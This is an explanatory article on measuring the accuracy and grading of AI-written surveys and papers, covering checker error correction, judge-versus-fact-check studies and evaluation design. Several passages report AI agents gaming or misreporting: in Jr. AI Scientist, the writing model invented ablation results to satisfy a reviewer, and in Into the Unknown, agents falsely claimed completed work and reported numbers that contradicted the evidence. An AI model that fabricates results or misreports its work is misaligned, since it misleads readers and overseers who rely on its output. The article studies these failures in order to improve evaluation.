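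The researchers watch for drift by monitoring accuracy on the hidden test claims, whose answers cannot change in a dispute. They also plan a new expert review whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. They number each version of the labels so that others can tell which one a score refers to. However, the test claims can reveal only the kinds of error the researchers thought to plant. Drift may also become a greater risk because the researchers intend to have models settle most disputes.

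Fixed labels can also be unreliable. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with SciFact's labels on 29 of 188 claims, and Huang and colleagues found that the abstract did not justify SciFact's label in 12 of those cases. One claim labeled as supported was that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind that label found no convincing association for common variants of the gene, but its data suggested a higher risk for carriers of a rare variant.

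### How the checker changes the result

A checker can misjudge how much of a text is sound by rejecting supported claims or accepting unsupported ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of supported claims that it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects.

Huang and colleagues tested several checkers on the same 621 claims, about 60% of which they label as supported. They report sensitivity as "recall". The other figures in this table are approximate because they are calculated from the published results by assuming that exactly 60% of the claims are supported.

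| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of claims it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 41% | 81% | 32% |
| GPT-Researcher | 99% | 26% | 89% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 88% | 78% | 62% |

An evaluator could therefore report that 32%, 62% or 89% of the same claims were supported. SAFE relies on short extracts from search results and often rejects a claim when they don't contain the evidence. GPT-Researcher gathers more material but tends to accept a claim if a source covers the same topic.

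### Correcting for the checker's errors

If the evaluator knows the checker's sensitivity and specificity, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can correct the result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways in which a claim can be accepted. The checker may accept a supported claim correctly or an unsupported one by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

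The observed rate is the share of claims that the checker accepts, and the true rate is the share that are really supported. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing by (sensitivity + specificity − 1) gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

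Suppose a checker accepts 55% of the claims in a set of surveys. If its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.85, the share of claims that are true is (0.55 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.75, or 53%. If a stricter checker with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.95 also accepts 55%, the share is 0.50 ÷ 0.70, or 71%.

The evaluator has to estimate both error rates from human-labelled claims, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends reporting a confidence interval that accounts for it. If the 55% came from 1,000 claims, and the evaluator had measured the error rates on 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, the 95% interval would be about 46% to 61% for the first checker and 62% to 81% for the stricter one. Ignoring the uncertainty in the error rates would make both intervals much too narrow.

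*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. For GPT-Researcher, the denominator is 0.99 + 0.26 − 1 = 0.25, so a 2-point error in the observed rate becomes an 8-point error in the corrected rate. If a checker accepts supported and unsupported claims equally often, the denominator is zero and no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts.

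The corrected rate can also be negative, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model that decided whether pairs of review comments were similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. Even if no pairs were similar, this model would be expected to label 3.2% of them as similar. An observed rate of 2% would therefore give a corrected rate of about −1%. The researchers set such results to zero.

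The formula assumes that the checker has the same error rates on the labelled sample as on the texts under evaluation. A checker tested on short claims from web pages may do worse on claims about mathematical papers, and its error rates may also differ from one model's writing to another's. It is therefore safest to draw the labelled sample from the texts under evaluation.

An alternative called PPI++ starts from human checks of a random sample of the texts' claims. If people find that 60% of the sample is supported, while the checker accepts 50% of the sample and 55% of all claims, the simplest version adds the checker's 5-point difference to 60% and estimates that 65% of all claims are supported. The full method first multiplies the difference by a factor chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

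Both methods depend on accurate human labels, but the specialists' 60.8% puts that accuracy in doubt. If people accept a false claim that the checker rightly rejects, the checker's sensitivity will look too low, and the first formula will make the corrected rate too high. The people labeling the sample should therefore see the evidence for and against each claim, and the evaluator should test them with some claims whose answers are known.

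### When a low result reflects the text

If every claim in a text is supported, a checker with a sensitivity of 0.75 would still be expected to accept only 75% of them. An evaluator who doesn't know the checker's sensitivity can't tell how much of a low result is due to the text rather than the checker.

In Onweller and colleagues' test, the checker judged that the cited pages supported 48% of GPT-5.4's claims. If the true rate were 90%, the checker's sensitivity could be at most 53% (0.48 ÷ 0.90). SAFE's 41% shows that such poor checkers exist. Onweller and colleagues did not report how often their checker agreed with people, so their result alone can't rule out that it was this poor.

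Comparisons between texts are more reliable. If the checker has the same error rates for two writers and accepts supported claims more often than unsupported ones, its mistakes shrink the measured difference between the writers but don't reverse it. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a support rate of 77%, 29 points higher than GPT-5.4's, so under these conditions the true difference would be at least 29 points. But if the checker wrongly rejects one model's claims more often because they are longer or more technical, part of the difference could come from the checker.

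The most direct way to find the cause of a low result is to read a sample of the rejected claims. In the example with an observed rate of 55%, both checkers reject 45 of every 100 claims. If the checker has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, about 5 of those 45 are sound, so the low result mostly reflects the text. With the stricter checker, about 18 of the 45 are sound, so wrong rejections account for a large part of the low result.

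## What happens when the same texts are graded and checked

An evaluator who has both a judge's mark and a check result for the same texts can measure how far the two diverge. They can disagree in three ways:

- **Level:** grades are high although the checks find many errors.
- **Ranking of systems:** the system with the best average grade is not the most accurate one.
- **Ranking of texts:** among texts by one system, the better-graded ones are not the more accurate ones.

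Grades and fact checks can agree on which system is better but disagree on how good its surveys are. Suppose that surveys by system A average 4.8 out of 5, with sources that support 60% of their claims, while surveys by system B average 4.6 and 50% (invented figures). The grades are high and the support is poor, but both measures put A first. The grades are therefore a safe guide for choosing between the systems, but not for deciding whether to believe a survey by A. Even A's best-graded survey may be its least accurate, because the averages don't show how individual surveys compare.

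### High grades and poor checks

Yang and colleagues, who built the survey-writing system DeepSurvey, measured the quality and citation support of surveys from five systems. MiMo-V2.5 wrote the surveys, checked their citations and graded them from 1 to 10 on 11 criteria. The overall grade gives 40% of the weight to core quality (such as organisation and relevance), 40% to depth and 20% to writing. Yang and colleagues measured citation support by recall and precision, as in AutoSurvey.

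| System | Overall grade | Grade for academic rigour | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSurvey | 8.34 | 8.51 | 63.0% | 56.9% |
| SurveyForge | 8.07 | 8.28 | 50.3% | 42.1% |
| AutoSurvey | 7.96 | 8.50 | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| SurveyX | 6.99 | 6.31 | 19.4% | 12.5% |
| LiRA | 5.69 | 5.16 | 44.2% | 22.7% |

The top three systems scored about 8 out of 10, although 37% to 56% of their claims lacked support from the cited papers. When Yang and colleagues used AutoSurvey's original 5-point scale, both AutoSurvey and DeepSurvey got full marks for coverage, structure and relevance.

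The academic rigour scores of AutoSurvey and DeepSurvey did not reflect their support rates, although the criterion covers citation practice and the fair presentation of earlier work. The two systems scored practically the same for rigour despite a 19-point difference in recall. LiRA supported as many of its claims as AutoSurvey did, but its overall grade was 2.3 points lower, mainly because it scored 1.4 for relevance and 2.6 for comprehensiveness.

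Yang and colleagues also removed parts of DeepSurvey one at a time. Without the component that plans the writing and verifies citations, the share of citations that led to an identifiable paper fell from 99.6% to 61.0%. Recall fell only from 63.0% to 59.3%, because the support check leaves out citations that match no paper. This version's overall grade was 7.15. A version without DeepSurvey's own literature search had 97.0% identifiable citations but a grade of only 6.03. The version in which about two in five citations led nowhere therefore scored more than a point higher. (Some of those citations may be badly formatted references to real papers.)

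Grades are not always high, however. In October 2025, researchers at Stanford and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, a conference at which AI models were both the main authors and the reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports on the conference's 253 complete submissions. Three models graded every paper from 1 to 6 with the same instructions. GPT-5 gave an average of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. Only Gemini's average was above the scale's midpoint of 3.5.

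The organisers also ran an automated search for every reference. It found a match for all the references in 111 papers (44%) and flagged at least one reference as a possible fabrication in the other 142 (56%). The papers therefore had both high grades and poor references when Gemini was the judge, but not when GPT-5 was.

The 56% figure probably includes some papers whose references are all real. If the search wrongly flagged 1% of real references, a paper with 30 real references would have a 26% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.99³⁰). Bianchi and colleagues don't report how many flags a person confirmed.

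A low grade doesn't prove that the judge found the errors either. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) describes seven papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system. The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven, but it didn't identify any of the most serious faults that the human evaluators had found.

Texts can also do well on both grading and fact-checking. *ScholarStack* (2026) presents a system that turns a collection of papers into structured notes for other tasks. In one test, the model Qwen3.8-Max wrote the "related work" sections of 64 papers twice, once from the full text of the references and once from the notes. A judge graded each section, and an audit compared the section's claims with the references.

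| | Written from full texts | Written from structured notes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.20 |
| Support from references (1 to 5) | 4.23 | 4.44 |
| Claims labelled true | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Claims with a wrong citation | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Claims that could not be verified | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| False claims | 1.8% | 1.2% |

Two features of the test may explain why the texts had both high grades and accurate citations. The writer received a fixed list of real references with their contents, so it didn't have to recall or find any. The judge received the references too, so it could compare them with the text. The test didn't vary these conditions, so it can't show which mattered more.

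### Five agents that rebuilt published papers

A judge whose marks are too high would still be useful for choosing between systems if it ranked them by accuracy. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, provide the clearest test of this, which they call PaperRecon. They took 51 recent papers from leading conferences on artificial intelligence and had coding agents write each one again. (A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run programs.)

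For each paper, an agent received a summary averaging 463 words, the figures and tables, the reference list with abstracts, the section headings and, where available, the code, and had to write the full text. The researchers could then compare every claim in the new version with the original paper. They tested five combinations of agent and model, using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In one combination, called Teams, several copies of the model worked together.

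The grade measures how well the new paper covers the original's content. GPT-5.4 drafted a list of points that each section should include, usually 10 to 15, and the researchers reviewed it. GPT-5.4 then scored each point from 1 (absent) to 5 (complete, with correct details). The average also includes scores for figures and tables.

In a separate check for errors, GPT-5.4 extracted the factual claims from the new paper and marked those that contradicted the original. Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-examined these contradictions with access to the original's source files and code, and withdrew any false alarms. The error count includes only serious errors, such as a wrong number or an invented result. The researchers examined 97 of the remaining errors by hand and confirmed 96%.

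| Agent and model | Grade (1 to 5) | Errors per paper | Rank by grade | Rank by fewest errors | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 10.4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Code Teams, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.82 | 9.8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.59 | 3.0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 3.49 | 12.0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 3.26 | 10.2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
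| **Total** | | | | | **18** |

For n systems without ties, the rank correlation is:

rank correlation = 1 − (6 × total of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

With five systems, this gives 1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.1. A value of 1 would mean that the better-graded agents always made fewer errors, and −1 that they always made more. The grade therefore barely predicted which of these agents was more accurate. Choosing the agent with the best grade would have led to more than three times as many errors per paper as choosing GPT-5.4.

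Five agents are too few for a firm estimate of the correlation, and only a value of exactly 1 or −1 would be statistically significant at the 5% level. Four of the agents also had similar error counts, between 9.8 and 12.0. Sonnet 4.6 made 0.2 more errors per paper than GPT-5. If it had made slightly fewer instead, the correlation would have been 0.5.

Miyai and colleagues describe a trade-off between presentation and accuracy. The comparison between the newest Claude Code and Codex agents fits that description, but a trade-off across all five agents would produce a clearly negative correlation. The results fit better with presentation and accuracy being largely separate abilities.

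The scoring method helps explain how a paper with many errors can get a good grade. The judge checks for the expected points, so a paper can include all of them and lose few marks for ten false statements elsewhere. Another PaperRecon measure supports this explanation. Miyai and colleagues calculated how much each new paper's citations overlapped with the original's. The rank correlation between this overlap and the grade is 0.9, compared with 0.1 for errors. Both the overlap and the grade rise when an agent includes what the original included.

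The errors were also mostly in the technical sections. With Sonnet 4.6, a single Claude Code agent made 8.3 of its 10.4 errors in the sections on methods and experiments, and 0.2 in the abstract. The highest grade for its work, 4.37, was also for the abstract. A reader who decided from the abstract whether to trust the paper would be looking at its most accurate part.

Three reviewers with experience at leading conferences compared pairs of the generated papers. Their preferences and the grades had a Kendall's tau of 0.58, which means they agreed on the order of roughly 79% of pairs, ignoring ties. The grade is therefore a reasonable measure of what reviewers like, but it doesn't measure how many errors a paper contains.

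The error counts also have weaknesses. The hand check measured false alarms but not missed errors. GPT-5.4 selected the claims that went on to the second stage, so any mistakes it missed in its own papers were not checked further, and its count of 3.0 may be too low. The counts are also per paper rather than per claim, which puts an agent that makes more claims at a disadvantage.

### Changes that improved both results

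Giving the agents more information improved the grade and reduced the number of errors. For 12 of the papers, Miyai and colleagues replaced the usual summary with one of about 1,492 words that described the method and experiments in more detail.

| Model in Claude Code | Grade, short summary | Grade, long summary | Errors, short summary | Errors, long summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 3.49 | 3.64 | 8.8 | 5.8 |
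| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.83 | 4.17 | 9.8 | 2.3 |

Many of the errors probably arose because the agent needed a detail missing from the summary and made one up. The longer summary supplied more of these details, which also helped the agent cover the expected points. Evaluators who can control what the writer receives therefore don't have to choose between quality and accuracy.

The size of a difference in grade is still a poor guide to the difference in accuracy, because a grade about 0.3 points higher can come with far fewer errors or far more. With the long summary, Sonnet 4.6's grade rose by 0.34 and its errors fell by about three-quarters. In the main test, it scored 0.27 higher than GPT-5.4 but made 3.5 times as many errors.

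Newer models also did better on both measures. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the grade rose from 3.26 to 3.59 and errors fell from 10.2 to 3.0. From Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6, the grade rose from 3.49 to 3.86, but errors fell only from 12.0 to 10.4. In both families a higher grade came with fewer errors, but the size of the increase was a poor guide to how much accuracy had improved.

The same was broadly true across subjects. Papers on language processing had the highest average grade (3.77) and the fewest errors (6.0), while papers on multimedia had the lowest grade (3.47) and the most errors (10.7). Miyai and colleagues suggest that the language papers were easier to rebuild because their mathematics was less complex. If some papers are harder for every agent, grades and accuracy will tend to rise and fall together across papers, even when they rank the agents differently. This pattern is tentative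 because there were only four papers on language processing and five on multimedia.

More capable agents still need to be checked. *Into the Unknown* (October 2026) tested nine agents on open research problems taken from 15 papers. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity checks. The most common problems were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and false claims of completed work (68). GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Claude-Opus-5.5 on four, while the other six never passed.

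No submission passed every requirement, so all nine agents scored zero on the strictest measure. Their scores on individual requirements still differed. Evaluators need these scores to compare agents, but they can make an agent look successful even if every paper it writes contains a false claim.

### Rankings in other studies

Grades agree better with fact checks in DeepSurvey's tests of five systems than in PaperRecon. The rank correlation between the overall grade and citation support is 0.7 for recall and 0.9 for precision. Yang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with GPT-5-mini and with Gemini 3 Flash, using each model both to grade the surveys and to check their citations. The correlations were 0.9 for both measures with GPT-5-mini, and 0.7 for recall and 0.5 for precision with Gemini. DeepSurvey came first in all three evaluations.

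The two studies' results may differ because their systems varied in different ways. In DeepSurvey's tests, all five systems used the same writing model but found and organised their sources differently. A better set of sources could improve both a survey's content and its citations. In PaperRecon, the agents received the same material but used different models, so differences in how freely a model fills gaps had more effect. The studies also checked different things. DeepSurvey checked whether the cited papers supported the text, while PaperRecon checked whether the text agreed with an original paper. Each study tested only five systems, so chance could also account for much of the difference.

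*ScholarStack* tested six systems by having them write literature reviews on 25 topics. The overall rank correlation between their quality grades and their overlap with the references in expert surveys was 0.77, but one system was a serious exception. LangChain's research tool had a grade of 7.42 out of 10 but shared only 13 references with the experts across all topics, while Claude Code's research tool had almost the same grade, 7.54, and shared 171.

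This overlap doesn't measure whether the other references exist or support the text, and four of the six sets of results come from an earlier study. Still, the example shows that a judge may barely distinguish between reviews based on very different literature. In the comparison of related-work sections, the structured notes did better in both the grades and the audit, but with only two methods, the grades and the audit would agree half the time by chance.

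DeepResearchEval, discussed in an earlier section, found a clearer reversal. Of nine commercial systems, Manus had the highest share of statements confirmed by web search but the second-lowest quality grade. Together, these studies suggest that grades sometimes rank systems correctly and sometimes fail badly, and that an evaluator can't tell which from the grades alone. They don't support a general rule that better-graded systems are less accurate.

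### Better-graded papers from the same system

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) compares 18 papers written by one system, so differences between writing models don't affect the comparison. The system starts from a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method, runs experiments and writes a new paper. It produced six papers from each of three published papers. DeepReviewer-14B, a model trained to review papers, graded all 18 on a scale of 1 to 10.

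One of the researchers, who knew the original work well, then chose the best paper from each group after examining the text, results and code. In one group, the chosen paper scored 6, while others scored 6.25 and 6.50. The researchers found more false numbers and claims in these higher-scoring papers than in the chosen one.

This is direct evidence that a judge can prefer the less accurate of two papers, but it comes from very few papers, and Miyai and colleagues don't give error counts. The comparison is also partly circular. The researcher had chosen the paper for its quality, so the rejected papers were likely to look worse on a second reading.

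The judge's marks did carry some information, since they tended to agree with the researcher's choices, but they failed in particular cases. The three chosen papers averaged 5.75. All 18 averaged 5.30, so the 15 rejected ones must have averaged about 5.21. In the FARS study, too, human reviewers recorded more violations in papers they gave low marks, though they had seen the code before deciding.

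Changes to a draft provide stronger evidence about cause, because the underlying research stays the same. Jr. AI Scientist received comments from an automated reviewer during writing. When the comments called for more ablation studies, which remove part of a method to measure its contribution, the writing model often invented some. These false results raised the review score because they matched the comments and the reviewer couldn't distinguish them from the results of real experiments.

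Telling the writing model not to invent results didn't solve the problem by itself. Giving it a clear summary of the real experiments helped more, much as the longer summaries did in PaperRecon. But at least two of the three chosen papers still described additional experiments that never took place.

None of the three papers cited a nonexistent work, so they would have passed a check of whether their references exist. But some of their citations were irrelevant, and the figures didn't support some of the claims made about them. An evaluator who compared the grades only with an existence check would have found no disagreement.

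A much larger comparison should be possible with the Agents4Science papers, since each has three model grades and a reference check. Bianchi and colleagues don't relate the grades to the reference checks. The public table on the conference website, Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions*, lists the grades, the degree of AI involvement and an automated audit of each paper's code, but not the results of the reference check. To make the comparison, a researcher would have to collect the warnings that the organisers posted beside the papers on OpenReview, or check the references again.

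Nobody appears to have published an analysis that compares grades with flagged references. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026), an independent study of the public reviews, examines how the three models differed but doesn't make this comparison. For 49% of papers, the highest and lowest grades were at least 3 points apart. The models rated their confidence 5 out of 5 in every review, so these ratings can't help an evaluator find the unreliable grades.

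The study does mention one paper that received 1 out of 6 because the reviewer thought it cited a nonexistent AI model, "GPT-5-2025-08-07". It presents this as a successful fact check, but the model exists. The name is OpenAI's label for the GPT-5 version released in August 2025, and GPT-5 was one of the conference's reviewers. That label was probably missing from the training data of the reviewer, whose average grade matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A correct detail apparently led to the lowest possible grade, so comparing grades with flags would be informative only if the flags were confirmed.

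If the grades had a standard deviation of 1 point, comparing the 142 flagged papers with the other 111 would usually detect a difference of about 0.4 points, which is a moderate effect. But a lower average for flagged papers wouldn't prove that the judges noticed the references, because careless authors may also produce weaker research.

### Which results are self-assessments

Only two of these studies clearly include self-assessment in the strict sense.

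| Texts | Writer | Judge | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys in DeepSurvey's main test | MiMo-V2.5 | MiMo-V2.5 | Same model |
| PaperRecon, GPT-5.4 papers | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | Same model |
| PaperRecon, GPT-5 papers | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Same family |
| PaperRecon, Claude papers | Sonnet 4 and 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Different companies |
| Jr. AI Scientist papers | Sonnet 4 | DeepReviewer-14B | Different companies |
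| *ScholarStack* related-work sections | Qwen3.8-Max | A judge described as independent | Unrelated, as reported |
| Agents4Science papers | Many models | GPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mixed |

The models used to write and judge papers at Agents4Science often came from the same families. Of the accepted papers, 62.5% used GPT models, a third used Gemini, and a third used Claude. But GPT-5 was the harshest judge, so general differences in leniency seem to have mattered more than any preference for its own family.

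In PaperRecon, GPT-5.4 gave its own papers 3.59 and both sets of Sonnet 4.6 papers more than 3.8. It may still have inflated the scores of its own papers, and no unrelated judge graded them for comparison. Inflation of 0.1 points would account for their whole lead over the Sonnet 4 papers, which scored 3.49.

DeepSurvey offers a better comparison. MiMo-V2.5, which had written the surveys, gave the five systems an average grade of 7.41, compared with 7.25 from GPT-5-mini and 7.42 from Gemini 3 Flash. If all three judges graded the same surveys, which Yang and colleagues don't state explicitly, MiMo-V2.5 was hardly more generous to its own work than the other two were. This fits the evidence from earlier sections that most of the gap between grades and fact checks doesn't depend on self-preference.

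MiMo-V2.5 wasn't unusually generous as a checker of its own citations either. On average, it found support for 44% of the claims, compared with 45% for GPT-5-mini and 35% for Gemini. But for AutoSurvey alone, the three figures were 44%, 57% and 49%. That range of 13 points is larger than the 6 points that separated AutoSurvey from SurveyForge in the main test.

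## Designing an evaluation that reports both results

Because the choice of judge or checker can change a result this much, an evaluator should settle the method before seeing any results. A sensible order is to decide what the result is for, check the references, check a sample of claims, grade the content, have people audit part of the work, and report each measure separately.

### Deciding what the result is for

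A company choosing a writing system needs to know how the systems' surveys compare on average, but that comparison may be little help to a doctor who wants to rely on one survey and needs to know whether its references and claims are sound.

| Purpose | What to check | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on one text | Every reference, and every claim the reader will act on | Individual errors |
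| Choosing a system | A few claims from each of many texts | Differences between systems on the same topics |
| Tracking a system over time | The same, with an unchanged judge, checker and prompts | Changes since the last version |

The purpose also determines the minimum standard. An untraceable reference may be tolerable in a draft that an expert will rewrite, but not in a medical guideline. The evaluator should write down any minimums and weights before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to choose ones that favour a preferred system.

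### Checking references and sampling claims

The evaluation should check references first because a program can look them all up with little effort. Finding nonexistent papers at this stage also avoids the work of checking whether they support a claim. A person should confirm each reference that the program flags.

Claims take longer to check, so most evaluators check a sample. They should draw it at random from the whole text, since errors can be concentrated in particular sections, as they were in the methods and experiments sections of PaperRecon's generated papers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the uncertainty of such a result. If p is the share of claims with support and n is the number of claims in the sample, then:

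95% margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If sources support 60 of 100 sampled claims, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.096, or about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. *SurveyG* (2025), which describes a survey-writing system, samples 100 pairs of claims and citations per survey. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 370 claims.

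The formula assumes that the claims are independent, but claims from the same survey tend to share strengths and weaknesses. A system that found poor sources for one topic will probably make many unsupported claims in that survey. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the *design effect*. With m claims from each survey and a correlation of ρ between claims in the same survey:

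design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would be equally informative. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) explains that the margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. The next table assumes a correlation of 0.1 and a support rate of 60%.

| How the evaluator draws 100 claims | Design effect | Equivalent independent claims | Margin of error |
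|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from each of 100 surveys | 1.0 | 100 | ±10 points |
| 5 from each of 20 surveys | 1.4 | 71 | ±11 points |
| 20 from each of 5 surveys | 2.9 | 34 | ±16 points |

The correlation varies between tests, so the evaluator should estimate it from the data. When Miller allowed for related questions in three sets of test results, the standard error tripled in one and rose by only about 10% in another.

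Clustering matters when the evaluator wants to generalise to a system's other surveys. For a verdict on a single survey, all the claims come from that survey, and the margin of error can shrink. If the survey contains 300 claims and the evaluator checks 100 of them, the margin falls from about 10 percentage points to 8, because a third of the claims have been checked.

The difference between two systems' results includes the uncertainty of both. If the support rates are 60% and 70%, each from 100 independent claims, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could be due to chance. Miller recommends testing both systems on the same questions and analysing the differences question by question, which removes some of the variation caused by hard and easy topics.

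### Grading the content

The judge should come from a different model family than the writer to reduce the risk of self-preference. The tests described earlier can show whether a particular judge still favours text from related models.

The judge's instructions should separate the content grade from the citation check. *InsightRAG* instructs its judge not to reward length or the number of citations, and not to infer that a citation is fabricated. A separate audit checks whether citations are faithful to their sources. The judge's grade is then easy to interpret because it measures only the text's coverage, relevance and structure.

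If the rating and the fact check aren't separated, judges may treat precise detail as evidence. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) describes a report on lifelong learning that had no references but included details such as "60.82% power reduction". A Gemini judge wrote that the citations might be fictional but still rewarded the report for being specific. Telling a judge to ignore sourcing won't stop it from rewarding invented details.

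Even judges from different model families can agree more with one another than with people. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), model reviewers' scores for conference papers correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. The GPT reviewer's scores averaged 7.3 and the Claude reviewer's 6.1, while human scores averaged 4.3.

### Correcting many judge scores with a few human ones

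People can't grade every text, but they can grade enough to show how far off the judge's scores are. The PPI++ correction described earlier for checkers also works for grades. It belongs to a family of methods called *prediction-powered inference*.

Suppose a judge gives 400 surveys an average of 4.5 out of 5. Experts give a random 50 of them an average of 3.9, while the judge's average for the same 50 is 4.4. The judge's average is 0.5 points too high on those surveys, so the corrected average for all 400 is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4.0.

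The experts' 50 grades could have produced an estimate without the judge, but combining the two is more precise. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human grades that would be equally precise on their own:

effective number of human grades = h ÷ (1 − r² × (1 − h ÷ N))

Here h is the number of texts that people graded, N is the total number of texts, and r is the correlation between the judge's grades and theirs. With 50 human grades, 400 texts and a correlation of 0.7, the effective number of human grades is 50 ÷ (1 − 0.49 × 0.875), or about 88. If the experts' grades have a standard deviation of 0.6, the margin of error falls from 0.17 to 0.13. At this correlation, the effective number could not exceed 98 however many texts the judge graded, because the estimate of the judge's error would still depend on the same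 50 human grades.

A model judge adds almost no information if its scores correlate weakly with human grades. At the correlation of 0.15 found between model and human reviewers of conference papers, 50 human grades combined with the judge's scores would be about as informative as 51 human grades alone. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if r² is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and discarding its scores if r² is below 0.2. He also recommends at least 30 human grades for each system or condition, and considers results from fewer than 15 too unreliable to report.

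The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with 1-to-5 ratings, uncorrected judge scores produced the most false findings when a common measure of agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge with a consistent bias but little random error gives precise but wrong results, so the bias looks like a real difference between systems.

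One of his examples, with simulated data, compares ordinary feedback on practice job interviews with a plainer, shorter version. The simulation made the plain version better by 1.5 points out of 25, but also made the judge score longer feedback higher. The judge's scores showed almost no difference (−0.08 points), although its agreement with people was 0.83. After correction with 15 human grades per version, the plain version was ahead by 1.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The correction didn't require knowing about the judge's bias towards length.

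The method has several limits:

- **The texts for human grading must be a random sample.** If experts grade only the surveys that look suspicious, their corrections will not fit the rest. Most versions also assume that earlier results don't influence which texts people grade next, though *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops one for rankings that allows this.
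- **The human-graded texts must be new to the judge's designers.** Someone who has adjusted the prompt after seeing the judge's mistakes on those texts will underestimate its errors elsewhere.
- **It corrects averages, not individual grades.** A survey with a 4.5 from the judge doesn't become a 4.0, because the judge may have been right about that survey and a full point too generous about another.
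- **It inherits the experts' errors.** These include any false references that they didn't look up.

The audit should therefore include some external checks as well as grades. Models can help by suggesting problems for people to confirm. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers raised significant problems more often than the best human reviewer of a paper did, but their points were less often correct. The auditors also need to examine some passages where the model found nothing wrong, to find what it misses.

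### Validating each measure separately

Evaluators often validate a scoring method by comparing its results with people's choices between pairs of reports. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such choices can also validate the individual measures that make up the score. It uses ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer-science questions that scores each report by averaging four measures. Citation precision and citation recall measure whether the cited sources support the report's claims. Answer recall is the share of the necessary points that the report includes, and answer relevance is the share of its paragraphs that address the question.

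Five experts ranked reports from six systems, three at a time. The benchmark's overall score matched their preference in 51.6% of pairs, close to the 55.0% rate at which two experts agreed with each other. Ties were possible, so a random guess would be right in about a third of cases. Each separate measure did worse than the overall score, matching the experts in 34.5% to 47.3% of pairs.

In a smaller test, experts rated each measure directly and ranked the reports. The table shows how often the benchmark matched each kind of judgement across 60 pairs.

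| Benchmark's measure | Agreement with experts' overall preference | Agreement with experts' rating of the same measure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% |

If Hwang and colleagues had compared answer recall only with people's preferences, it would have looked worse than guessing. A preference combines everything the reader cares about, so someone may prefer a report with fewer of the necessary points because it has better sources, even if the benchmark counted the points correctly. A citation measure can also agree with people's preferences without measuring citations well, since better-written reports may also have better citations.

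Some of the remaining disagreement arose because the experts had chosen their own claims when they rated citations. When Hwang and colleagues had the experts and the judge assess the same claims, agreement rose to 69% for citation recall and 75% for citation precision, and the judge was usually more lenient. To validate a citation measure, people should check the same claims as the judge, against the same sources and under the same definition.

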